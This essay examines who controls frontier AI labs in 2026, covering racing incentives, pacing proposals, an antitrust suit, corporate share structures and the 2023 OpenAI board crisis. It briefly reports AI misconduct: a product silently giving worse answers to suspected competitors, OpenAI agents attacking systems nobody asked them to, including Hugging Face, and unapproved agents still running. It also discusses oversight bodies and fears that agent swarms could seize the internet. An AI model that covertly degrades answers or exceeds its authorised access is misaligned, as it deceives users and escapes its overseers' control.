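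Konwinski also thinks that companies which control access will come to see themselves as governors of the technology. His example is an Anthropic policy that let its product silently give worse answers to users who appeared to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers protested, but Konwinski objects that the company thought the decision was its to make. The policy also protected Anthropic from competition. Project Glasswing raises a similar question about commercial interest, because three of the launch partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. They run so much of the world's software that any sensible list of partners would probably include them, but outsiders have no way to check how much their business ties counted.

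Aviation supports only part of Konwinski's case. Investigators publish what they learn from crashes, but nobody may carry passengers in an uncertified airliner. To correct errors, outsiders need evidence and enough access to test it, and a lab can provide both without releasing a model to everyone. Konwinski wants a research commons with frontier-scale compute, paid for by governments, philanthropists and companies, rather than openness regardless of the consequences. He concedes that the commons could not match the largest labs' budgets. If it succeeded, it would be one more developer able to release a dangerous model. Schneier and Lie ask for independent audits, published performance figures and funded access for researchers, which would help correct errors without adding that risk.

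Some of the arguments for a small frontier depend heavily on leaders understanding their own systems, and outside correction matters most where they don't. A founder who is free to accept losses has no reason to do so if she doesn't know that a model is dangerous, and her engineers' knowledge is of little use if it never reaches her. In the calculation, poor understanding raises each developer's chance of error, and having fewer labs gives no protection if they all misunderstand the same thing. A single project would be the most exposed, because no rival's experts would be working on similar systems and able to spot what its leaders had missed. The argument that fewer labs are easier to inspect depends least on leaders' understanding, because a competent inspector can find a fault that a chief executive has overlooked.

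## The case that nobody is in control

Some people think that even the leaders of AI companies can't change the course of frontier development. Critics who say that too few people decide, and those who want to keep the number of frontier developers small, both assume that these leaders can. They argue that a chief executive has the authority to stop a training run but lets it continue because her rivals would carry on, her investors would object and the world might be no safer. Meanwhile, her company keeps handing more work to AI systems, which its staff have less and less time to check.

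Some of the people who talk this way work at the labs. In early September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Two days later the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he did not want to contribute to its race with OpenAI, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger's personal estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade was above 10 per cent.

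### Why each lab keeps going

Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a trap in which each company can slow its own work but none can slow the others. A lab that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier, with little benefit to anyone's safety. The table shows this choice for two labs, using invented scores from 0 (worst) to 4 (best) that combine profit and safety as each lab's leaders see them.

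| | Lab B slows | Lab B continues |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A slows | A scores 3, B scores 3 | A scores 0, B scores 4 |
| Lab A continues | A scores 4, B scores 0 | A scores 1, B scores 1 |

If lab B slows, lab A scores 3 by slowing too and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A scores 0 by slowing and 1 by continuing. Continuing gains A one point whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both continue and score 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both slowed. This can happen without either lab being reckless or mistaken. Economists call it a collective-action problem, and the two-player version is the prisoner's dilemma.

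A regulator could change the result with a penalty. Since continuing gains a lab one point, any penalty of more than one point makes slowing the better choice, whatever the rival does. If the regulator catches only half of those who break the rule, the penalty has to be more than two points.

Verification also helps because labs face the same choice with each new model. Knowing what a rival is doing doesn't change either lab's score in a single round, but over repeated rounds each lab can promise to slow for as long as the other does. A lab that secretly breaks the promise gains one point a round until its rival finds out. Both labs then continue, and the cheating lab loses two points a round compared with keeping the deal. If inspectors catch it after one round, it has lost more than it gained by the end of the next round. If they take three rounds, it is still ahead a round later. If automated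 research turned those three rounds into a lead that nobody could close, its rival might never get a chance to punish it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that limits on training and release should take effect only once a set number of labs have signed, much as a treaty does once enough countries ratify it. With two labs, this makes signing safe. If the other lab signs, both slow down and score 3, and if it doesn't, both continue and score 1, as they would have anyway. But someone still has to enforce the deal, and in a larger group a lab may prefer to stay out and let the others slow down.

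The table leaves out a good deal, most importantly that leaders who fear losing control of their own systems should also fear racing ahead alone. The 4 may therefore be too high. If that fear lowered it to a 2, each lab would prefer to slow down whenever it expected its rival to do so. The labs would then need reassurance more than punishment, and good verification might be enough.

Slowing is also a matter of degree. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic recently postponed pre-training its next model by six weeks. No agreement with its rivals required the delay. A lab that leads by several months can delay by several weeks and still be ahead.

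Governments face a similar choice. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "we can't pause" because China won't. Yet rivals have verified each other's promises before. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite 1987, when Washington and Moscow opened their missile sites to each other's inspectors. IFP, a US think tank, recommends using America's AI talks with China to prepare ways of verifying limits on automated AI research. This would probably be harder, because missiles are easier to count than experiments inside a data centre.

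### The calls of September 2026

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling for slower improvement in AI capabilities. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

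He had seen little sense in a slowdown in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. By 2026, he argued, researchers could learn a great deal from the models they had, and an extra year or two might greatly reduce the risk. He used "pacing" to mean that labs would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and that outside evaluators would confirm they had done so.

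His plan began with evaluators working inside each lab with employee-like access, and Anthropic committed to this on its own. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where the law made that difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The evaluators could provide the verification that the two labs in the table lack, but they could not penalise a lab that went too fast.

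Altman agreed within hours and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. He said progress would remain rapid, but "it should be slower than it otherwise could be". Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. According to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026), Musk had suggested during the summer that competitors spend a week or two reviewing each new model. Competitors would know what to look for, but they would also gain from any delay they caused.

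Other executives rejected the premise. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said every lab already had the responsibility, the incentive and the ability to move at a safe pace, and mentioned the "significant liability" that companies face if their models do harm. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harms it could be made to pay for, but it is a weaker deterrent against a catastrophe whose damages would exceed what the company owns. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said market forces made new laws unnecessary. Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed deliberate pacing but warned that a handful of companies must not control it.

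Two days after the essay appeared, President Trump called its premise a "sick conspiracy", as Grech (2026) recounts in *Dario Is Right*, and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

### The November plan

On 30 November Amodei set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Labs would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and host embedded evaluators. They would also face speed limits on AI that builds AI, and a broader duty to pace development. He still opposed a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

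The speed limit is the newest part. A lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that a 14-day version already applies inside Anthropic. The wait would matter most when progress was fastest. For a lab that takes 12 months to produce a new generation, 90 days adds at most 25% to that time. If automated research cut development time to one month, the same wait could extend it to four. In practice the delay would be shorter, because the lab could keep working with its older models.

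Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block training or release. He wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." A legal mandate would add the penalty missing from the September plan, but only for labs the law covers. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass human intelligence. Labs would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

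David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. He argued that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while firms that make many small, custom models cannot. The arithmetic partly supports him. A $10 million compliance bill would be 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion, and 20 per cent for one with sales of $50 million. Lawmakers could exempt small models, but VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about those, especially when users can download them and remove the safeguards. A rule can help the company that proposes it and still make everyone safer, so Sacks's charge is a better argument for letting someone else write the details than for having no rule.

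### The subscribers' lawsuit

The labs may also break the law if they agree to slow down together. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They allege that the companies formed an illegal agreement, largely on 12 September, when the other leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's essay. They argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. They also cite as evidence a July letter in which lab employees described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

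The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing on restraint in private, but not to a lab slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for one before starting work, as Fortune reported in *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

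Two shops deciding whether to cut their prices could face the same incentives as the labs. Both would profit if both kept prices high, but each gains by undercutting the other. Antitrust law bars them from agreeing to keep prices high because customers benefit from the competition. The case for exempting AI labs is that a race between them may harm people outside the companies, so an agreement to hold back would protect the public instead of exploiting it. But the labs could also use such talks to discuss prices, which is a good reason to have an official present.

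### How organisations give control away

Competition explains why a lab might not slow down even when its leaders want to. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that organisations also lose control from within. People give control away "one delegation at a time", rather than AI taking it from them, until nobody is in a position to say no.

A manager might tell an AI agent to reorder supplies whenever stock runs low. The agent keeps the instruction but not its purpose, and goes on ordering after the manager has changed jobs and the company has dropped the product. In a 2026 survey for a company that sells tools to control agents, 82 per cent of organisations had found agents running that nobody had approved. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who cite the survey, advise treating the figure as rough.

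They propose three measures. The first is a named person for every consequential decision. Before anyone acts, a record would state who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether the decision could still be reversed. It would cover releases and the choices that lower-level staff make before them. Each agent would have a named owner, a stated purpose, limited permissions and an expiry date.

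Such a record might have helped the engineer in the invented release, whose worrying result ended up in an appendix. Her request for another week would have counted as an objection, and the chief executive would have had to give written reasons for overruling it. The record would not help if nobody noticed a problem, and it would do nothing about rivals. It could also make people timid. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of surgeons who refuse the sickest patients to keep their death rates low, so they would judge a decision by whether it was reasonable at the time, whatever its outcome.

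The second measure is an outside supervisor who can stop a short, published list of actions, such as starting a training run above a set size or letting agents work outside a secure test environment. The labs would pay into a common fund so that none paid its own supervisor, and the supervisor would not report to the chief executive. Embedded evaluators, by contrast, can only look and report. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that evaluators could remain independent without the force of the state behind them. He argues that if they earn a fifth as much as the engineers they sit beside, they will eventually apply for jobs at the lab. He compares the arrangement to Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

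Of the three, only the supervisor could directly stop a lab that wanted to continue. But a contract binds only the labs that sign it, and a lab facing an expensive stop could withdraw or move the work abroad. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore think lasting supervision will need a law. Even a legal power has little effect if nobody uses it. The Swiss financial regulator had voiced concern about Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers over it, but never used the strongest of them before the bank collapsed in 2023.

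Under the third measure, each lab would publish how long a model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. It would also say in advance which checks must be complete before the next step. If building time fell from twelve months to four while checking still took six, outsiders could see that the lab was starting new models before anyone had finished checking the old ones. The figures would not show that a model was safe, because the length of a review does not determine its quality. Nor would they slow any lab down unless the rule about unfinished checks was binding, and a lab that bound itself alone would be back in the top right-hand corner of the table.

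A lab could publish its decision records and both times without waiting for anyone, so they are a useful start, though the labs could comply fully and keep racing. There is little evidence that any of this works in an AI lab. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw on fifty older mechanisms, from referees to bank supervision, and say that theory does not establish that their own proposals will work. Three of the four disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

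### Handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 AI leaders argued over whether people should ever deliberately give up some decisions. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. People who hold this view often use the example of driverless cars, arguing that once a machine is clearly safer than a human driver, insisting on the human leads to more deaths. Mills also cited a February interview in which Amodei said that society would want AI to take over "life-critical, safety-critical cases", though he had said elsewhere that people would want to stay in charge of many things even if they made worse decisions.

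Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic, but the company replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that Axios's report had confused AI that governs society with AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He favoured much of the second kind, but wanted limits where it threatened severe job losses or let AI build its successors without enough human supervision. Axios stood by its report, according to Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting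 humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks.

Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He has a point, since these companies all sell systems that take over more of people's work.

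His distinction between governing and completing tasks holds for any single task, but less well for thousands together. Whether people can take tasks back matters as much as who formally governs. By September Claude was writing more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's code. Nobody had put Claude in charge of Anthropic, but the company's engineers would find it hard to take all that work back. A city that lets AI set its traffic lights can switch to a timetable if something goes wrong. If AI runs most of its departments, the city can't easily take the work back, like a ministry that has dismissed its caseworkers. The council can still vote, but it has little choice except to accept what the systems propose.

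### Do the labs really have no choice?

The belief that "we cannot stop alone" is convenient for a company that profits from continuing, because it lets the company warn of catastrophe, keep selling its products and leave the responsibility with rivals or Congress. Karpf thinks Amodei believes his own warnings but argues that he puts commercial ambition first. Karpf writes that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that he was not worried enough to delay the company's stock market listing, which went ahead in November.

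Lobbying gives sceptics another reason for doubt. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused tech companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI has called for national safety requirements, and a company can honestly prefer one federal rule to many state ones. But until a federal rule exists, defeating a state rule leaves the company free to continue without it.

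Amodei answers the charge of self-interest by saying that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also argues that other companies follow a careful company's example, in what he calls a race to the top. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies soon take an interest. Rivals may well copy practices that are easy to copy, but they are less likely to match a long delay, because they can use it to get ahead.

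A lab that competition forces to continue and a lab that is happy to race may behave alike, since both keep going and both can call for rules. Their responses to measures that put them at little disadvantage, or that bind their rivals equally, are better evidence of which kind of lab each one is. For example, no competitor prevents a lab from publishing who can stop a training run. And if leaders fear losing control as much as they say, they should be willing to slow down alongside a rival whose restraint they can verify.

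The recent delays show that a lab can hold back for at least weeks or months. A lab that stopped for years would probably lose its place, and the others might well continue without it, so one lab could not realistically undertake alone the longer slowdown that Amodei says is needed. But four men who run or chair leading labs endorsed the same direction within a day, and they could probably change course together if a government were willing to enforce an agreement.

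## Who holds the votes at the leading companies

Not all of the executives who endorsed slower frontier AI development in September answer to someone who could require it. In most companies, shareholders elect the directors, who appoint and can dismiss the chief executive, so whoever holds most of the votes ultimately controls the company. At SpaceX and Meta, the chief executive holds most of the votes himself. Anthropic and OpenAI each let a body that is meant to put a public mission ahead of profit choose some or all of their directors.

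### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic closed its initial public offering on 20 November 2026, having sold 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The public can buy only this class. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, describes four other classes.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
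| A | Public investors, founders and others | Yes | One per share, together 49.9 per cent of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires one |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | No | 50.1 per cent of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
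| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon owned 14.6 per cent of Anthropic after the offering and Google 13.4 per cent, not counting a small dilution from extra shares. Together they own more than a quarter of the company, but their Class N shares give them no vote on its directors, though their contracts may give them other influence. If either company sells its Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally convert to Class A and gain votes. Those votes come out of the 49.9 per cent that Class A holders share, so the sale reduces the influence of the other Class A holders without affecting the founders'.

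### How four founders can direct the majority

Many technology founders keep control through shares that carry ten votes each. If all other shares carry one vote, a founder needs one-eleventh of the shares, about 9.1 per cent, to have half the votes. Anthropic's seven co-founders would struggle to stay above that threshold together. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, puts their holdings at about 240 million Class A shares each. Anthropic has placed 846.8 million shares, about 5 per cent of the company, in a fund for public benefit, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. The co-founders therefore own about 10 per cent between them, and each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity.

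After these donations, the founders would own about 2 per cent of Anthropic. Shares with ten votes each would then give them only 17 per cent of the votes, whereas the Class F share gives them 50.1 per cent however much they donate and however many shares Anthropic issues. The founders may also keep the votes of some donated shares. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that two charities have given Dario Amodei irrevocable authority to vote their stock, under contracts filed with the prospectus.

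The seven are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann, whom Anthropic has called a co-founder, is not one of them and has no say over the share, according to Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*. A majority of the continuing founders decides how to vote it, so four are enough while all seven remain. Those four would own less than 6 per cent of the company. The Amodeis, who are siblings, would need two of the other five to agree with them.

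The number of founders' votes needed for a majority falls as founders leave. Six founders would still need four votes, five would need three, and three would need two. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that if no majority agrees, the Class F votes generally follow the split among Class A votes. For example, if six remaining founders divide evenly over a merger and Class A holders favour it by 60 to 40, the Class F votes also split 60 to 40, and the merger passes with 60 per cent of the whole vote.

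A deadlock therefore leaves the decision to the Class A holders, but the founders are a large bloc among them. The founders hold about 1.68 billion Class A shares, more than Anthropic sold in the offering. If all seven founders voted against every buyer in the offering, the founders would win without using the Class F share.

The share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days, which could take decades. Dina also reports that each founder can confidentially name ranked successors, so outside shareholders cannot know who might inherit a say.

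The general vote at Anthropic elects only three of the company's seven directors. The founders can choose those three by themselves, but they cannot choose the other four, who make up a majority of the board. Headlines about the seven founders controlling Anthropic leave out this limit.

### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

Anthropic created the trust because it thought its status as a public benefit corporation was not enough. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form does not make directors directly accountable to the other people their decisions affect. Trustees with no financial stake in the company were meant to provide that accountability by choosing directors. Under its charter, the trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026. Zinner notes that one of those four seats needs an additional approval, so the trust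 may not be able to fill all of them on its own.

Four of the trust's five seats are filled. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported Stubbs's appointment in October. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms. They choose their successors by majority vote, without shareholder involvement, after notifying a committee of the board.

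None of the four trustees is known for AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Such trustees may be a reasonable choice, since their main job is to pick directors, and outsiders with established careers have less to fear from annoying a chief executive. But they can replace directors over a dangerous model only if they know it is dangerous, and these four would depend on others to tell them.

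The trust also has no authority over daily management or strategy. Trustees who opposed a release would first have to persuade the directors. If that failed, they could remove the directors they had elected and appoint others, who could then dismiss the chief executive or tell him to delay the release. These steps are possible in a dispute that lasts for months, but they would be of little use to the engineer in the invented case, where the launch is less than two days away.

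Under the charter in force before the listing, Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The pseudonymous loops, in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), presumes that this notice was meant to let the trust's directors prevent an action they disliked. Theo Francis of the Wall Street Journal may also have had this in mind when he wrote, in Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), that the trust could block important decisions.

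For part of 2026, the trust had the power to elect a majority of the board, but its trustees had left a seat unfilled. Jay Kreps, a director, resigned in May, and on 7 October loops still counted one vacancy among the trust's four seats. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, with the chief executive breaking ties. He could not break a tie when he had a conflict of interest, as he surely would in a vote on his own job, but a motion to dismiss him would still have failed if the six had split evenly.

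### How others can change the trust

Outsiders could not read the agreement that governs the trust until 26 October, when Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements with its prospectus. The charter, which they could already read, had no provision for shareholders to override the trust. Converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several classes of stock. Yet when Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that sufficiently large majorities of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. This led loops to infer that the mechanism must be in the then-unpublished agreement, and to urge Anthropic to release it.

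Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The Class E shares give employees a vote on specified protections, and Rijo reports that a holder who goes to work for a rival loses the shares. On Mowshowitz's reading, neither the founders nor the outside investors can remove the trust on their own, which protects it against a shareholder revolt over lost profits.

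It protects the trust less well against management. Suppose the directors chosen by the trustees dismissed Amodei for releasing a model too early, and the other founders backed him. The founders would need the support of the employees, whom they had hired and whose stock might lose value during the dispute. The employees might side with the trust, especially since many joined Anthropic because of its concern with safety. But they would have to choose between four trustees they rarely see and the leaders they work for.

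Control of the company depends on circumstances as well as on the number of Class F and Class T shares. While relations are good, the founders run the company and the trust advises and appoints. In a dispute, the trust has the stronger legal position on the board, but the founders have a better chance of changing the rules. If enough founders leave, the trust gains power because its share does not expire.

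### Companies under one or two founders

SpaceX absorbed xAI, the lab that Elon Musk founded in 2023. Before SpaceX offered shares to the public, Musk held 85.1 per cent of the votes. A founder whose shares carried ten votes each, while everyone else's carried one, could reach that figure with about 36 per cent of the shares.

Issuing new shares reduces a founder's share of the votes slowly. If Musk kept all his shares, SpaceX would have to add new votes equal to 70 per cent of the existing total to bring him down to half. Selling a small part of the company in one-vote shares would add far fewer. The directors can in principle dismiss Musk, but he can choose who they are.

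Mark Zuckerberg has a similar position at Meta with a smaller holding. The Information reported in August 2026 that he had more than half of the votes and less than 15 per cent of the shares. Meta's Class B shares carry ten votes each. A person who owned 13 per cent of a company, all in such shares, would have about 60 per cent of the votes if every other share carried one vote. At Meta's annual meetings, outside investors have repeatedly supported proposals to give every share one vote, but Zuckerberg's votes have defeated the proposals.

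Zuckerberg's votes would let him delay a model for safety, but he rejected the premise of Amodei's call to slow down. Musk endorsed the call and could act on it immediately. Both men could slow down without their boards' approval, but their boards could not make them do so if they refused.

Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has Class A shares with one vote each, Class B shares with ten and Class C shares with none. In early 2025 Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together had slightly more than half of the votes, nearly all of them through Class B. Neither had a majority alone, so they could outvote the other shareholders only by voting together. Sundar Pichai, not either founder, was chief executive, and the head of Google DeepMind has no comparable votes to use if Pichai overrules him. Google has sometimes been cautious under this arrangement. It announced a chatbot called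 LaMDA in 2021 but kept it from general use for more than a year, partly because managers worried about its safety and the company's reputation. It hurried to catch up after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Founder control on this scale is no longer unusual. Lichtenberg notes that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. The labs are unusual in how many people outside the company a founder's decision might affect.

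Ownership and control vary as much among Chinese labs as among American ones. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Chinese company records in early 2025 showed that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, controlled about 84 per cent of it. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, took money from larger companies, and Alibaba reported in 2024 that it had acquired about 36 per cent. At Alibaba itself, a partnership of senior managers can nominate most of the directors. If shareholders reject a nominee, the partnership can appoint someone else until the next annual meeting. This resembles Anthropic's trust in form, but Alibaba's partners are insiders and shareholders, and Anthropic's trustees are meant to be neither. These percentages don't measure what the Chinese state could demand of the companies.

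### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit organisation, and a non-profit still has formal control. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation has had the right to appoint all the directors of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business, and to replace them at any time. This right does not depend on the size of the Foundation's stake, so Microsoft cannot appoint any directors even if it owns more of the company. At the restructuring the Foundation owned about 26 per cent and Microsoft about 27 per cent, but both figures are out of date because OpenAI has since raised a great deal of new capital.

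On paper, the Foundation has more power than Anthropic's trust because it chooses the company's whole board. But at the restructuring, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on that board. If the board approved a reckless release, nearly the same people would decide whether to dismiss the directors responsible. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, obtained a promise that within a year at least two of the Foundation's directors would not sit on the company's board. Two independent directors could put an objection on record, but they could not outvote the rest.

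The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Few bodies at any lab have a clearer right to overrule management. The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can even halt a release. The company's directors also agreed to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide questions of safety and security.

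Kolter testified at trial that the committee had delayed some releases. His testimony is valuable because most of the powers in this field have never been used, and it shows that management accepted a delay at least sometimes. It is weaker evidence of how management would respond if the committee wanted to stop a flagship product for months while rivals shipped theirs, because managers can accept a short delay without giving up anything they badly want.

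Power over releases also applies only late in a model's development. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems were still in internal training and testing, so refusing to launch them would not have prevented the damage. The committee could have demanded safeguards only if someone had told it what the agents were doing.

### Five days in November 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its greatest formal power and fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days. The board belonged to OpenAI's non-profit and had six members: Altman, Greg Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Investors had no votes over the board, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on it.

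On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman with four of the board's six votes. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave almost no detail. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company. Microsoft learned of Altman's dismissal shortly before the public did.

Nobody seriously disputed the board's legal right to do this, but over the weekend investors and executives pressed the directors to take Altman back. The directors refused and on Sunday night appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive. By Monday morning Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group and said it would have jobs for their colleagues.

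With that offer, employees who disliked the dismissal no longer had to choose between accepting it and looking for work. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. The employees had money at stake as well as loyalty, because a planned sale of their shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and that value was unlikely to survive if nearly everyone left.

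Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, Bret Taylor joined as chairman, and the economist Larry Summers joined as a director.

OpenAI's directors had formal control throughout, but within five days they could not use it. After dismissing the chief executive, they could not make 700 employees work for his replacement. If those employees had left, the board might have kept the models and the company's name without the people who knew how to improve the models. The employees had no votes, but the company could not replace them as a group. Microsoft had no vote either, yet it could offer them jobs, which mattered more than a board seat would have.

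The directors who fired Altman won two concessions: he came back without his board seat and accepted an independent investigation. He rejoined the board in March 2024, after the investigators concluded that the old directors had acted within their discretion but that his conduct had not required his removal. The directors had weakened their own position by having no permanent successor ready and never giving the staff an explanation that might have divided them. A board with published evidence of a serious danger and a respected replacement already at the company might have kept Altman out.

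The episode is also better evidence about dismissing a chief executive than about stopping a model. A board that ordered a three-month delay would ask far less of its staff, and few engineers would resign over it. Kolter's committee may therefore be more effective than the 2023 directors were, even though it has less power.

Anthropic's trustees would face the same difficulty as OpenAI's old board, and Anthropic's founders also have votes. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave before they could defeat the directors. If Mowshowitz reads the filing correctly, Anthropic's staff and founders could defeat the trust by voting. Employees would then have a lawful way to settle such a dispute without wrecking the company, and the trustees would have good reason to find out what the staff think before acting.

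### Who can dismiss the chief executive, and who can stop a release

The table gives the formal powers at each company and the uses of them that have become public.

| Company | Who can remove the chief executive | Who can stop a release | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A majority of the board; the trust elects four of its seven members | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board can overrule them | No removal. Management paused general releases of new advanced models in November 2026 |
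| OpenAI | The company's board, which the Foundation appoints | Management, or the Safety and Security Committee | The board dismissed Altman in 2023 and took him back within five days. The committee has delayed some releases |
| SpaceX (xAI) | The board, but Musk's votes decide who sits on it | Musk and the managers under him | No removal. A halt would be Musk's own decision |
| Meta | The board, but Zuckerberg's votes decide who sits on it | Zuckerberg and the managers under him | No removal. A halt would be Zuckerberg's own decision |
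| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | The board, which Page and Brin can together replace | Alphabet's management | No removal. Managers held back LaMDA in 2021 |
| DeepSeek | Liang, as controlling owner | Liang and the managers under him | No removal. A halt would be Liang's own decision |

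## Who supplies the money, the chips and the engineering

Even a founder whom nobody can outvote has to pay for compute, obtain chips and keep the engineers who know how to use them. A supplier has leverage over a lab when the lab can't quickly replace it, although using that leverage usually hurts the supplier too. Anthropic is the best case to examine because it had to disclose contract terms for its stock market listing that labs usually keep private.

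### What Anthropic has promised to pay

By 10 November Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, most of it for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). It has to pay $70.7 billion of this in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), published a week earlier, reported that the total excluded another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments.

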